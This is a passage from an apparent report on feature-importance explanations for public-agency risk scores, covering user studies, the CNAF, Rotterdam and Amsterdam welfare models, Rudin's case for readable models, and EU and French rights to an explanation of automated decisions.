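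In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) report a controlled experiment on 119 machine-learning practitioners. Those with access to interpretability tools spent about a fifth as much time on the task as those without, and their understanding of the data and the model was 17% less accurate. The researchers attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough.

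A developer who only glances at a list and finds it plausible would miss the overwritten arrears column. An agency can reduce that risk by having someone write down, for each top-ranked feature, when staff would have known the recorded value.

### What child welfare screeners found helpful

Unlike developers, caseworkers have to decide about one person, often within minutes. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county was introducing a risk score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. A LASSO regression trained on 461 features produced the score.

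The researchers first watched the screeners at work. Teams spent five to ten minutes on each case, much of it weighing facts that raised the risk against facts that lowered it. In a practice session on past cases, the teams received the score without an explanation and tended to disregard it when it conflicted with their own judgement. One team wished it knew "how we got to the score".

Zytek and colleagues then designed five displays:

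- local attributions for the child, computed with SHAP and labelled as "risk" and "protective" factors;
- a sandbox in which screeners could change up to four facts and see the new score;
- histories of similar children;
- a global ranking based on permutation importance;
- the distribution of each feature among past children with a given score, and the share of those children who were removed from home.

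The researchers left the display of similar children's histories out of the formal test because screeners feared it would encourage bias or self-fulfilling prophecies. They tested the other four displays with 13 screeners and with 12 data or social scientists with no screening experience. Participants read real descriptions of alleged abuse, with names changed, alongside scores and simulated data about the child. They decided whether to investigate and said which displays had helped.

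In 73 case reviews, the screeners marked the local attributions as helpful 91.8% of the time, the feature distributions 20.5% and the sandbox 16.4%. Nobody in either group ever marked the global ranking as helpful. The local attributions were the default display, which may have increased their lead. Still, zero is a poor result for the kind of list that AutoML software usually prints. Screeners had said earlier that the global ranking seemed intuitive but was better suited to training than to live decisions.

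The popularity of the local attributions does not show that screeners understood the model. When asked why they trusted it in a particular case, they gave 41 classifiable reasons, 13 of which were that the score or the explanation agreed with their intuition. Other comments revealed confusion. The model had one column for the child's age and separate yes-or-no columns for age bands, so a display could show a large contribution from an age band and none from age itself. Zytek and colleagues fixed this by adding up the related SHAP values and showing the total as a single entry.

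Another display was harder to fix. It listed missing dates of birth for two parents as a large protective factor, and one screener could not imagine how that protected a child. The display may have described the formula correctly, since a missing record can lower a score, but it made no sense as a description of the child's situation. Zytek and colleagues found that screeners mostly wanted information about the case, not about the model. The researchers add that a simple regression can confuse people if its features have no clear meaning for them.

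The study cannot show whether the displays improved decisions, because the data about the children were simulated and there were no real outcomes to compare with the screeners' choices. Zytek and colleagues saw no sign that screeners used explanations to correct errors in the model's logic. When screeners didn't believe a score, they tended to discount the model altogether.

The data and social scientists said the score had influenced them "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the screeners. One scientist deferred completely to the model after failing to understand a case. An experiment that uses such people in place of caseworkers could therefore greatly overstate how much caseworkers would rely on a score.

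### How call workers guessed what drove a score

Workers who get no explanation of a model's output make up their own. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Their screening tool shows either a score from 1 to 20 or a message that the case requires investigation. The county told workers little about the model because its designers feared that workers might manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted.

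The workers learned what they could by trial and error. They bet on the score before running the tool and discussed surprising results with colleagues. Some computed the score with and without a particular family member, which resembles the remedy of Bilodeau and colleagues. But removing a father from the report can change the number of parents and remove his criminal record at the same time, so the worker learns how much the father affects the score but not which fact about him matters.

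Many of the workers' guesses were right. They believed that younger children and repeated referrals led to higher scores, and the model gives both a positive weight. They also thought that more people in a report meant a higher score, which is true of parents, alleged perpetrators and alleged victims, but the number of children has a negative weight. Some believed that receiving public assistance raised the score, although the tool had stopped using welfare records in 2018. One call screener said that the allegations had no effect, then added new ones to a case and saw the score rise.

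Workers' beliefs about what raised the score affected how they used the tool. Those who thought that a high score came mainly from repeated referrals might decide it was too high if they knew that two separated parents kept reporting each other. A worker who believed that the type of allegation mattered was wary of entering too many allegations in case they raised the score unfairly. Even a basic explanation that correctly showed whether each feature raised or lowered the score would have corrected some of these mistakes. One call screener asked for the three things that had most influenced the score.

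Local attributions could help most when a worker knows something the data do not show. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the tool had counted the record of the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. The workers suspected this and overrode the score. An explanation that listed the father's record among the main contributors would have supported their suspicion, and might have alerted a less experienced colleague.

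Workers could sometimes compensate for the tool's flaws without any such display. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) summarises a separate analysis of the same agency, which found that workers' decisions reduced the racial disparities in the tool's recommendations.

Several of the problems that Kawakami and colleagues found have little to do with understanding the model, so even an accurate list of features would not resolve them. Some workers agreed with scores against their own judgement because managers monitored how often they overrode the tool. Others objected to the outcome the tool predicted, because they wanted to know whether a child was safe now, while the score concerned events over the next two years.

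### Whether explanations improved fraud decisions

To test whether explanations improve decisions, researchers need cases with known outcomes and a comparison group that sees the score without the explanation. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) had both in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. They studied three professional fraud reviewers at a large online merchant. The reviewers were private employees, but their task resembles much public casework. A model scores each transaction, the company's software approves or declines the clear cases, and reviewers look at most of the uncertain ones. They can approve a transaction, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague.

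The researchers used 500 real past transactions in each of seven conditions. About 15% of the transactions in the review group were fraudulent. In the first condition, reviewers saw only the transaction data. In the second, they also saw the model's score. Three more conditions each added an explanation from a different method, either LIME or one of two methods for tree models, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. Each explanation showed the six features with the largest attributions, in green if they pointed towards a legitimate purchase and in red if they pointed towards fraud. The last two conditions tested whether the content of an explanation mattered. One showed randomly chosen features, and the other showed irrelevant facts such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp.

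The main measure was the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. The researchers weighted the errors so that approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs the merchant $300 in refunds, penalties and further fraud, while declining a legitimate one costs $80, allowing for the chance that the customer pays another way or never returns.

| What reviewers saw | Revenue lost | Average time | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Escalated |
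|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 seconds | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56 seconds | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
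| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62 seconds | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

The score made reviewers about 28 seconds faster on average. That average includes a 600-second penalty for each escalation, so the fall in escalations from 5.9% to 2.2% accounts for about 22 of those seconds. Adding TreeSHAP to the score slowed reviewers by about 16 seconds, and adding TreeInterpreter slowed them by about 14. None of the explanations significantly changed the revenue lost, the accuracy or the share of cases escalated.

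The real explanations did not help the reviewers make better decisions, but they did increase their confidence. Reviewers were sure of their decision 12% of the time with the data alone and 24% with the score, and the real explanations added more than 10 percentage points. Reviewers also rated the quality of the information more highly when they had these explanations. An agency that relied on a staff survey would have judged the explanations a success. The random and irrelevant lists did not raise confidence in this way, so the reviewers evidently noticed what the explanations contained.

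All three reviewers saw the conditions in much the same order, starting with the data alone, then the score, then the explanations. Practice could therefore explain part of why they were faster with the score. It is less likely to explain why they then slowed down with the explanations, although they may have needed time to get used to TreeSHAP, the first explanation they saw.

The experiment demonstrated no benefit from these explanations, but it was also too small to rule out a substantial effect on decisions. Each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent transactions. The drop in fraud caught from 49% with the score alone to 39% with LIME amounts to about eight transactions, which could easily be due to chance. The experiment would have needed about 2,500 transactions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

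Jesus and colleagues (2021) had reached a more favourable conclusion in an earlier experiment with the same three reviewers. They measured accuracy on a sample in which half the transactions were fraudulent, and reported a significant improvement with explanations. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. With 15% fraud, a reviewer who approved everything would be 85% accurate. If all purchases had the same value, that reviewer would also lose about 13% of revenue. Both the accuracy and the loss would be higher than in any condition in the table.

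In interviews afterwards, the reviewers asked for displays that directed them to the relevant information and saved time. They also wanted to see how the highlighted features had related to past decisions, so they could learn when to trust them.

The housing agency could run a similar test, but it would have to measure whether households fared better, not whether the advisers' predictions came true. It could randomly assign households so that advisers see either the score alone or the score with local attributions, then compare how many households in each group lose their homes over the next year. The agency could test random or irrelevant explanations on past cases, where a misleading list would not harm a claimant.

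## Records of public agencies' deployed models

Experiments like these need an agency's cooperation, so most of what outsiders know about risk models in use comes from documents that agencies publish or that journalists and campaigners obtain from them. These records differ in what the agency disclosed about the features, how it computed the figures, what it claimed based on them, and what outsiders found when they checked. The fullest record comes from France.

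### France: a published table of weights

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF) oversees benefit payments to 13.8 million French households. For more than a decade, its local offices have used a risk score to help decide whose files to check. In Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF*, the legal officer of the campaign group La Quadrature du Net recalls that CNAF refused to give the group the code, saying that publication would undermine the fight against fraud. The group eventually obtained two obsolete versions, one with six variables blacked out and the other with three. La Quadrature du Net also quotes the director of a local office who defended the algorithm as neutral because "no one can explain why a file is targeted".

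On 15 January 2026 CNAF published the code of the version now in use. CNAF's accompanying *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains that the model predicts whether a household has been overpaid by at least €600 over at least six months. This was true of 18% of the 12,000 files used to build it. CNAF had selected those files at random for its yearly audits, so the training data do not reflect inspectors' earlier suspicions.

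In 2024 the previous version of the score led to 166,000 checks. That was under 1% of all CNAF's checks, most of which are automatic comparisons with other databases, but 46% of the checks that inspectors made on site. (CNAF also says that a third of the 166,000 took place on site, which would put the share nearer 60%.)

The model consists of two logistic regressions. One has 17 variables and covers the months before the state began to fill in claimants' income declarations automatically. The other has 11 variables and covers the months since. Each regression multiplies odds, where the odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*):

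odds of a large overpayment = base odds × odds ratio 1 × odds ratio 2 × …

Every variable has a reference category with an odds ratio of 1. Consider a single mother who earns 80% of the minimum wage, receives €300 a month of in-work benefit and €700 in benefits altogether, and declares no maintenance payments. In the first regression, her odds are 1.1 × 2.7 × 1.5 × 1.9 = 8.5 times those of a household in the reference category for every variable. If that household had a risk of 3%, hers would be about 21%.

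### Reading the weights

CNAF published no importance ranking. Its annex groups the variables by subject and gives the odds ratio for each category, the share of files in the category, and how many of those files had a large overpayment. These figures are enough to compute a ranking. The last column below gives the mean absolute marginal SHAP value of five variables in the first regression, in log-odds, calculated from CNAF's rounded figures.

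| Variable | Highest odds ratio ÷ lowest | Mean absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance payments on the income declaration | 1.9 | 0.32 |
| Income | 2.2 | 0.24 |
| In-work benefit | 2.7 | 0.21 |
| Total benefits received | 1.9 | 0.20 |
| File managed by a legal guardian | 3.3 | 0.07 |

Maintenance ranks first of the 17 variables by SHAP value. Guardianship changes the odds more than any other variable, but it ranks eighth because only 3% of files have a guardian.

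CNAF's maintenance variable seems to mark people who have to fill in the quarterly income declaration, whatever they write on it. The odds ratio is 1.9 both for households that declare maintenance payments and for those that declare none, and 1.0 only for households to which the question does not apply. A reader of that ranking would probably conclude instead that CNAF treats maintenance payments as suspicious. CNAF's own summary diagram gives the same impression, since it lists the presence of maintenance among the things that raise the risk.

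The weights also show the direction and shape of each effect. For example, the odds ratio is 1.0 for households with no income, 1.1 for those earning between 0.6 and 1.5 times the minimum wage, and 0.5 for those earning at least twice the minimum wage. The score thus favours the well-off, but it does not single out people with no income. CNAF explains that a household with no income to declare has less opportunity to make a mistake in declaring it.

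An odds ratio can point the other way from a simple average, because it reflects what a feature adds to the others rather than what it predicts alone. A government's own table contains two examples. Of the households receiving more than €525 a month in family allowances, 29% had a large overpayment, well above the general rate, yet the odds ratio for this variable is 0.8. These are mostly large families who may draw several other benefits, which the formula counts separately. Students who confirm that they are keeping their lodgings over the summer have a slightly below-average overpayment rate but an odds ratio of 1.8.

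### Features that stand in for excluded ones

The previous version of the model explicitly scored family type and nationality. CNAF's *Modèle DMDE 2018* gives single-parent families an odds ratio of 1.7 compared with couples with children, and claimants from outside the European Union an odds ratio of 1.6 compared with French citizens. That version also used the share of low-income claimants in the area. CNAF removed nationality, sex and address from the new model before choosing the variables. The new model also omits family type, and 98% of single-parent families now fall into a broad category called "other situations", which has an odds ratio of 1.

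Removing these features made little difference to who scores highest. According to the minutes in CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), single-parent families made up 43% of the highest-scoring 5% of files under the 2018 model. Under the new model, the share is 43% by the first regression and 40% by the second.

In the example, no feature in the single mother's score records that she is a single parent, but she earns a low wage, claims in-work benefit and has to file declarations every quarter. These features act as proxies, meaning they carry information about another characteristic, whether or not anybody intended it. Benefit records contain many proxies because benefit rules depend on who lives in a household, what they earn and where they come from.

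Nationality is harder to assess because the main account comes from one side of a lawsuit. La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations have challenged the system before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Their brief, La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), cites an internal CNAF study of October 2025. The study found that households in which the claimant or partner is from outside the EU are over-represented in the top 5% of scores under both the old and new models. According to the brief, CNAF called the study neither reliable nor significant. The organisations reply that it covered every recipient in 2024, so it has no sampling error. They get some support from the minutes of another meeting, CNAF's *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025), in which CNAF agreed with committee members that the two versions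 differed little for most of the groups studied.

The model can give foreign households higher scores on average even though it excludes nationality, because nationality may be related to the 17 variables it uses. The technology site Clubic (2026) concluded from the list of excluded data that a person's origin could not possibly influence the score. That is correct in the sense that changing only the nationality on a file would leave the score the same. But the weights don't show how nationality is related to the 17 variables in the population, so checking whether average scores differ requires a table of scores and nationalities.

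### What a fair share of checks would be

CNAF describes over-representation as a statistical finding, not a value judgement. Large overpayments occur in 31% of single-parent families, compared with 18% of all households. These families account for 27% of all large overpayments, which implies that they make up about 16% of households.

Single-parent families would receive 16% of the checks in a random draw, and 27% if checks were proportional to actual overpayments. They make up at least 40% of the top 5% of scores, and under the 2018 model they made up 49% of the top 1%. A single-parent family has about twice the risk of other households but is about four times as likely to be in the top 5%, because a high cut-off magnifies differences between groups, which can happen even if the scores are perfectly accurate.

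What share is fair depends on the purpose of the checks. One member of the ethics committee pointed out that no algorithm can satisfy every criterion of fairness at once. CNAF argues that means-tested benefits are the most prone to error, so any targeting will fall on poorer households, and that only random selection would avoid this. The claimants say this focus on poorer households is what makes the system discriminatory. The Défenseur des droits, an independent public watchdog, largely sided with them in an unpublished opinion. Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations* reports that the watchdog thought a presumption of indirect discrimination on economic grounds seemed established.

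The weights don't explain why overpayments happen either. CNAF's annex gives a reason for most of the weights. Having a partner without work, for example, has an odds ratio of 1.3, supposedly because couples forget to report that the partner has found a job. This is plausible, but the regression would give the same weight if the reason were something else.

Part of the pattern is arithmetic. A household that receives €80 a month cannot be overpaid €600 in six months, so a large total of benefits raises the risk by definition, as CNAF acknowledges. A threshold of €1,000 instead of €600 might produce different weights. The working group wanted to know how much the choice of threshold mattered, but CNAF thought rebuilding the model to find out would be too much work. CNAF had also decided to predict only overpayments before the weights were calculated. It defends that decision by estimating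 that 60% of overpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments.

A formula does not show how inspectors use its output. They receive the files sorted by score but can depart from that order. According to the working group's minutes, inspectors check almost all of the top 1%, but 37% of files scoring 0.9 or more under the old model went unchecked for a year. CNAF plans to monitor this, along with each group's share of the households checked. Publishing how often the checks find an overpayment in each group would be just as useful. If inspectors found overpayments far less often among single-parent families than among other households with the same score, the model would be overstating those families' risk.

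La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) welcomes the release of the code but argues that transparency alone is not enough. The French case supports this view, though openness made the argument possible, and both sides now quote the same odds ratios.

### Rotterdam: running the model

A table of weights can describe CNAF's model completely because each of its regressions is a single formula. Rotterdam's model was far less compact, with 500 boosted decision trees. The Dutch city used it from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. Accenture, the consultancy that built the first version, had promoted its approach as a way to reach unbiased outcomes.

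Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the magazine WIRED published their examination of the system in 2023 as *Inside the Suspicion Machine*. They had obtained the list of 315 inputs, which included age, sex, neighbourhood, command of Dutch, and caseworkers' impressions of the person. They also had the model file, so they could run the model.

The reporters created fictional welfare recipients, changed one fact at a time, and recorded how the score changed. It tended to rise for women, parents and people who spoke little Dutch. A feature list could not have replaced these tests, because the presence of "sex" among 315 inputs doesn't show whether the model uses it, and even a high ranking wouldn't show who is worse off.

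Access to the data preparation also revealed that the software replaced some of the caseworkers' written remarks with a note that a remark existed, so praise and criticism could count the same. An importance score for the resulting column would have reflected only whether a remark existed, which is quite different from what the column's name suggested.

Rotterdam had trained the model on past investigations instead of a purely random sample, so the model could learn from earlier choices about whom to investigate. The city's court of audit warned in 2021 that the system could produce biased results, and the city suspended it that year. Changing one input at a time also has limits, because the invented person may be as unrealistic as the impossible households that shuffling creates. The method shows what the model does with a given file, but not how many real people are affected.

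### Amsterdam: a readable model that still failed

Amsterdam set out to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes with Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. Caseworkers had previously done this by judgement. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of generalized additive model that people can read directly. It used only 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of past addresses, and left out nationality and sex. City officials hoped it would be more accurate and fairer than the caseworkers.

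Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, which had access to the model and the test results, reported in June 2025 that early tests found the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The developers reweighted the training data, and the gap shrank. In a live pilot in 2023, however, the model was biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did not outperform the caseworkers, and the city abandoned it.

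A readable model can wrongly flag one group more often than another even when everyone reads it correctly. Suppose a rule flags everyone with three or more past addresses, and it is applied to 1,000 blameless applicants from each of two groups. If 12% of the first group and 5% of the second have that many past addresses, the rule wrongly flags 120 people in the first group and 50 in the second. Those percentages depend on the applicants, so reading the rule doesn't reveal them. The gap can close or reverse with the next year's applicants even if the rule stays the same, so an agency has to count wrong flags by group and keep counting after launch.

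### Britain and New York: little to examine

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims to review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* mentions no published ranking of features, and the department says that some criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system. CNAF used to make a similar argument. Secrecy is more useful for facts that a claimant could misreport, such as savings, than for a date of birth, which the department can verify.

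The DWP's main claims are about the process around the model. It says staff will always make the decisions and that targeted reviews have already saved £1.7 billion. That figure covers the whole review programme, so it is not evidence about the new model. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a group of researchers, objects that only 21% of reviews find an error in payment and that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants. These objections are a reason to test the new model for the same faults, but nobody outside the department can do that without its features or scores.

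New York City's child welfare agency uses a model to select open investigations for additional review. Colin Lecher first reported the widely repeated figure of 279 variables in a 2025 investigation for the news site *The Markup*. The agency says the model is meant to direct attention to the children at greatest risk of severe harm and does not use race. The public has the count and some examples of the variables, but no ranking. It can learn very little from the count, because a model with 279 inputs may rely almost entirely on five of them. The model could also still use proxies for race, such as neighbourhood.

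Project Milk Carton's *The Number That Knocks* (2026), an advocacy newsletter, repeats the New York figure and describes a gap in the records behind the screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The tool uses records of Medicaid claims, public benefits, drug treatment and jail. The county has a record of a parent's therapy if Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, paid for it, but not if an employer's plan did. A high importance score for mental health treatment would therefore partly reflect which families have records with the county. The label has a similar weakness, because the tool predicts whether the county will remove a child from home, which depends on the county's own past decisions as well as on any harm to the child.

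### How these cases came to light

Each of these systems became known through a lawsuit, a leak, an audit, or a city's willingness to open its files, and journalists look for systems that seem likely to be unfair. The cases therefore cannot show how often deployed models contain proxies or how often agencies misdescribe their models. They can still disprove general claims. Amsterdam's pilot, for example, shows that a readable model can be unfair even without nationality or sex among its features.

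A register of all deployed models would provide a better sample. The British government keeps one, but *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (Computer Weekly, 2026) reports that as of early 2026 it held only 125 records, 11 of which mentioned fraud. The responsible department admitted to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that some expected cases were missing from it.

### Rudin's case for readable models

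Cynthia Rudin, who co-wrote two of the papers on permutation importance described earlier, thinks public bodies should seldom have to explain an unreadable model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a post hoc explanation cannot be entirely faithful, because one that matched the model in every case could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of people is wrong about the other 10%, and those people cannot tell that it is wrong about them.

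She also disputes that agencies must give up accuracy to get a readable model. Her best-known example is the COMPAS score for defendants, which can draw on more than 130 items of information. On data from Broward County, a simple rule is about as accurate. It predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A defendant can check those facts quickly, but a typing error among 130 items may go unnoticed.

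Rudin supports the general claim with the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict about equally well. She reasons that if this set is large, it probably contains at least one simple model. She proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for a high-stakes decision if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version of the rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

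The Rashomon set argument implies that a good simple model is likely to exist, but does not guarantee it. In Thackshanaramana's experiment, for example, logistic regression was about three percentage points less accurate on average than the tree models. Rudin could fairly answer that there are better readable models than an off-the-shelf logistic regression. Finding the best short rule or points table is a hard computational problem, and she lists the lack of easy-to-use software as one reason people don't try.

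Another objection is that simple formulas are not always easy to understand. Zachary Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), points out that a linear model may need so many heavily processed features that it is no clearer than a neural network. CNAF's regression comes close to this in places, such as its category for "other situations", which combines single parents, people living alone and couples in which only the claimant's partner works. The ethics working group warned that people who could not understand the grouping might become suspicious of it. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested people's understanding on two policy problems and found that they could understand black-box models with explanations about as well as readable ones.

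That result weakens the claim that readable models are easier for users, but not Rudin's point about faithfulness. People can feel they understand an explanation that is wrong, and feature scores made the professional fraud reviewers more confident without measurably improving their decisions. With a readable model, people are at least trying to understand the actual rule. Everyone can also see and dispute objectionable choices, such as the use of a defendant's age and sex in Rudin's one-sentence rule.

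Most agencies can measure how much accuracy they would lose by using a readable model. The housing agency could build a points table alongside its AutoML search and apply both to last year's cases. Suppose 60 of the 200 households at the top of the ensemble's monthly list later lost their homes, compared with 57 of the 200 at the top of the points table's list. The points table would then miss three more such households a month. The agency might decide that this is too many, or find that it could make up the difference by hiring another adviser.

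## What the law accepts as a reason for a decision

An agency that refuses someone help may have a legal duty to explain why, whether or not people can understand how its model works. The European Union, France and Canada define that duty differently. None of the provisions discussed here mentions feature-importance rankings, so an agency that wants to send a ranking as its explanation has to check whether it meets the requirements of the relevant provision.

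Suppose a claimant applies for a place on the housing agency's eviction-prevention scheme. Software scores the risk in each application and refuses any application that scores below 35 points, without anyone reading the file. The claimant's application scores 31. Her refusal letter lists the three factors that most influenced her score: rent arrears, changes of address and income.

The claimant's score comes from a points table she has not seen. The table gives 20 points for arrears of two months' rent or more, 4 for each change of address in the past two years, and 5 for a low income. For simplicity, this example assumes that the other lines of the table give every applicant 18 points. The claimant owes one month's rent, has two recorded changes of address and has a low income, so her score is 18 + 0 + 8 + 5 = 31.

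Of all applicants, 30% have the larger arrears and 80% have a low income, and the average number of address changes is 1.5. Her marginal SHAP values are therefore 20 × (0 − 0.3) = −6 for arrears, 4 × (2 − 1.5) = +2 for address changes and 5 × (1 − 0.8) = +1 for income. The letter correctly lists them in order of size.

### The right to understand and contest

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

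A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, although the actual assessment had led to the refusal. An Austrian court decided in 2019 that this information did not explain how the company had arrived at her score. A statement of equal weighting is close to an importance ranking in which every feature ties, so an agency that sends only a ranked list risks a similar ruling.

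A court in Vienna later had to decide how to enforce the 2019 decision, and asked the Court of Justice what the company had to tell CK. The Court answered that she could require an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The main purpose of this right is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, so the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The explanation must let people understand which of their data the company used, and the company must provide it even if the calculation is complex.

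The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could accept an answer as clear enough if it told CK how far different data would have led to a different result. It did not make this form compulsory. For the housing claimant, the answer would be that a third change of address or a second month of arrears would have got her a place, and her top-three list contains neither fact.

An expert appointed in Vienna had proposed a longer minimum list: CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. From those intervals, the housing claimant would learn that the agency treats all debts below two months' rent alike. The Court did not adopt the expert's list, but it objected only to complex formulas. Its reasoning does not obviously exclude a short points table with the claimant's entries filled in.

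If courts read "actually applied" literally, some feature-importance lists will not meet the requirement, however clearly the agency presents them. Suppose an agency scores people with H2O's stacked ensemble but sends them the list for the best single model. That list describes a procedure the agency did not apply to them. A list computed from an imitation of the model has the same problem wherever the imitation differs from the original.

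Dun & Bradstreet had argued that further details were trade secrets. The Court decided that a company making this claim must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria therefore could not apply a rule that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

The GDPR guarantees this explanation only when a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The claimant's refusal probably qualifies, because nobody read her file. Having an adviser sign the letter might not change that. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes the earlier ruling in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), where the Court held that a credit score itself counts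 as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. A court might apply the same reasoning to advisers who almost always follow their own agency's score, but *SCHUFA Holding* concerned a score that one organisation supplied to another.

### Whether the AI Act's right has started

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also covers decisions that officials make with a system's help. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people have a right to an explanation when they are affected by a decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, except for systems used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes systems that public authorities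 use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, so it would probably cover the housing agency's score.

The claimant could then ask the agency for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The main elements of a decision are not the same as the main features of a model, and here they would plausibly include the 35-point cut-off, which the letter does not mention.

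Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, Article 86 may have limited practical impact because it overlaps with the GDPR. The overlap is greatest for fully automated refusals like the claimant's. If an adviser had weighed the score against other evidence before refusing her, she might have had no right to an explanation under the GDPR, and Article 86 would have mattered more.

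It is unclear whether she can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and a consumer manual on the Austrian social ministry's website, Sozialministerium (2025), gave that date for Article 86. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) then postponed the main duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 by moving the start date of Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the postponement does not mention it, so on a plain reading it has applied since August 2026.

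The agency could reply that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, and that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply. The claimant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.

A clause on older systems is harder for her to overcome. The amended Act applies to operators of high-risk systems in service before Chapter III takes effect only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this excludes every such system in use today from Article 86 as well as from the postponed duties. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. An agency that did not significantly change its scoring system's design could therefore argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 until then.

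### What "weighting" means in French law

French law comes closer to asking for something like a ranking. The Journal officiel de la République française's *Décret no 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017) lists what an administration must tell a person who asks about an individual decision based on an algorithm:

- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision;
- the data it processed and where they came from;
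- its parameters and, where applicable, their weighting, applied to the person's situation;
- the operations it carried out.

The duty applies even when a decision is only partly automated. *Transparence des algorithmes publics*, Forteza's parliamentary question about how the family benefits agency CNAF was applying the law, describes a related duty to notify people whenever an algorithm has contributed to an individual decision, such as one about social benefits, grants or taxes.

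The words "applied to the person's situation" rule out a global ranking as a complete answer, because it is the same for everyone. They do not settle which local figure the agency should give. Even the claimant's simple points table offers several candidates:

| | Rent arrears | Address changes | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her record | 1 month | 2 | Yes |
| Points in the table | 20 for two months or more | 4 each | 5 |
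| Points she received | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| SHAP value, compared with all applicants | −6 | +2 | +1 |
| SHAP value, compared with accepted applicants | −15 | −2 | +1 |

The last row is calculated by assuming that 75% of accepted applicants have the larger arrears, 80% have a low income, and they average 2.5 changes of address. Arrears rank last by points received but first by both sets of SHAP values. Her two changes of address count in her favour when the agency compares her with all applicants, but against her when it compares her with those it accepted.

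For a formula like this one, "weighting" most naturally means the points in the table and the points she received. CNAF's published odds ratios could be used in the same way. A model of 500 decision trees has no such table. It might add 20 points for arrears if the claimant rents privately and 2 if she rents from a public landlord, so the agency has no single weight for arrears to disclose.

SHAP values are an obvious substitute, but the agency would have to choose a comparison group and a way of treating absent features, and the decree gives no guidance on either. The agency could avoid those choices by reporting how much the score changes when a feature changes slightly, but in a model whose score changes in steps, that figure would usually be zero. For example, another week of arrears would not change the claimant's score, although another month would.

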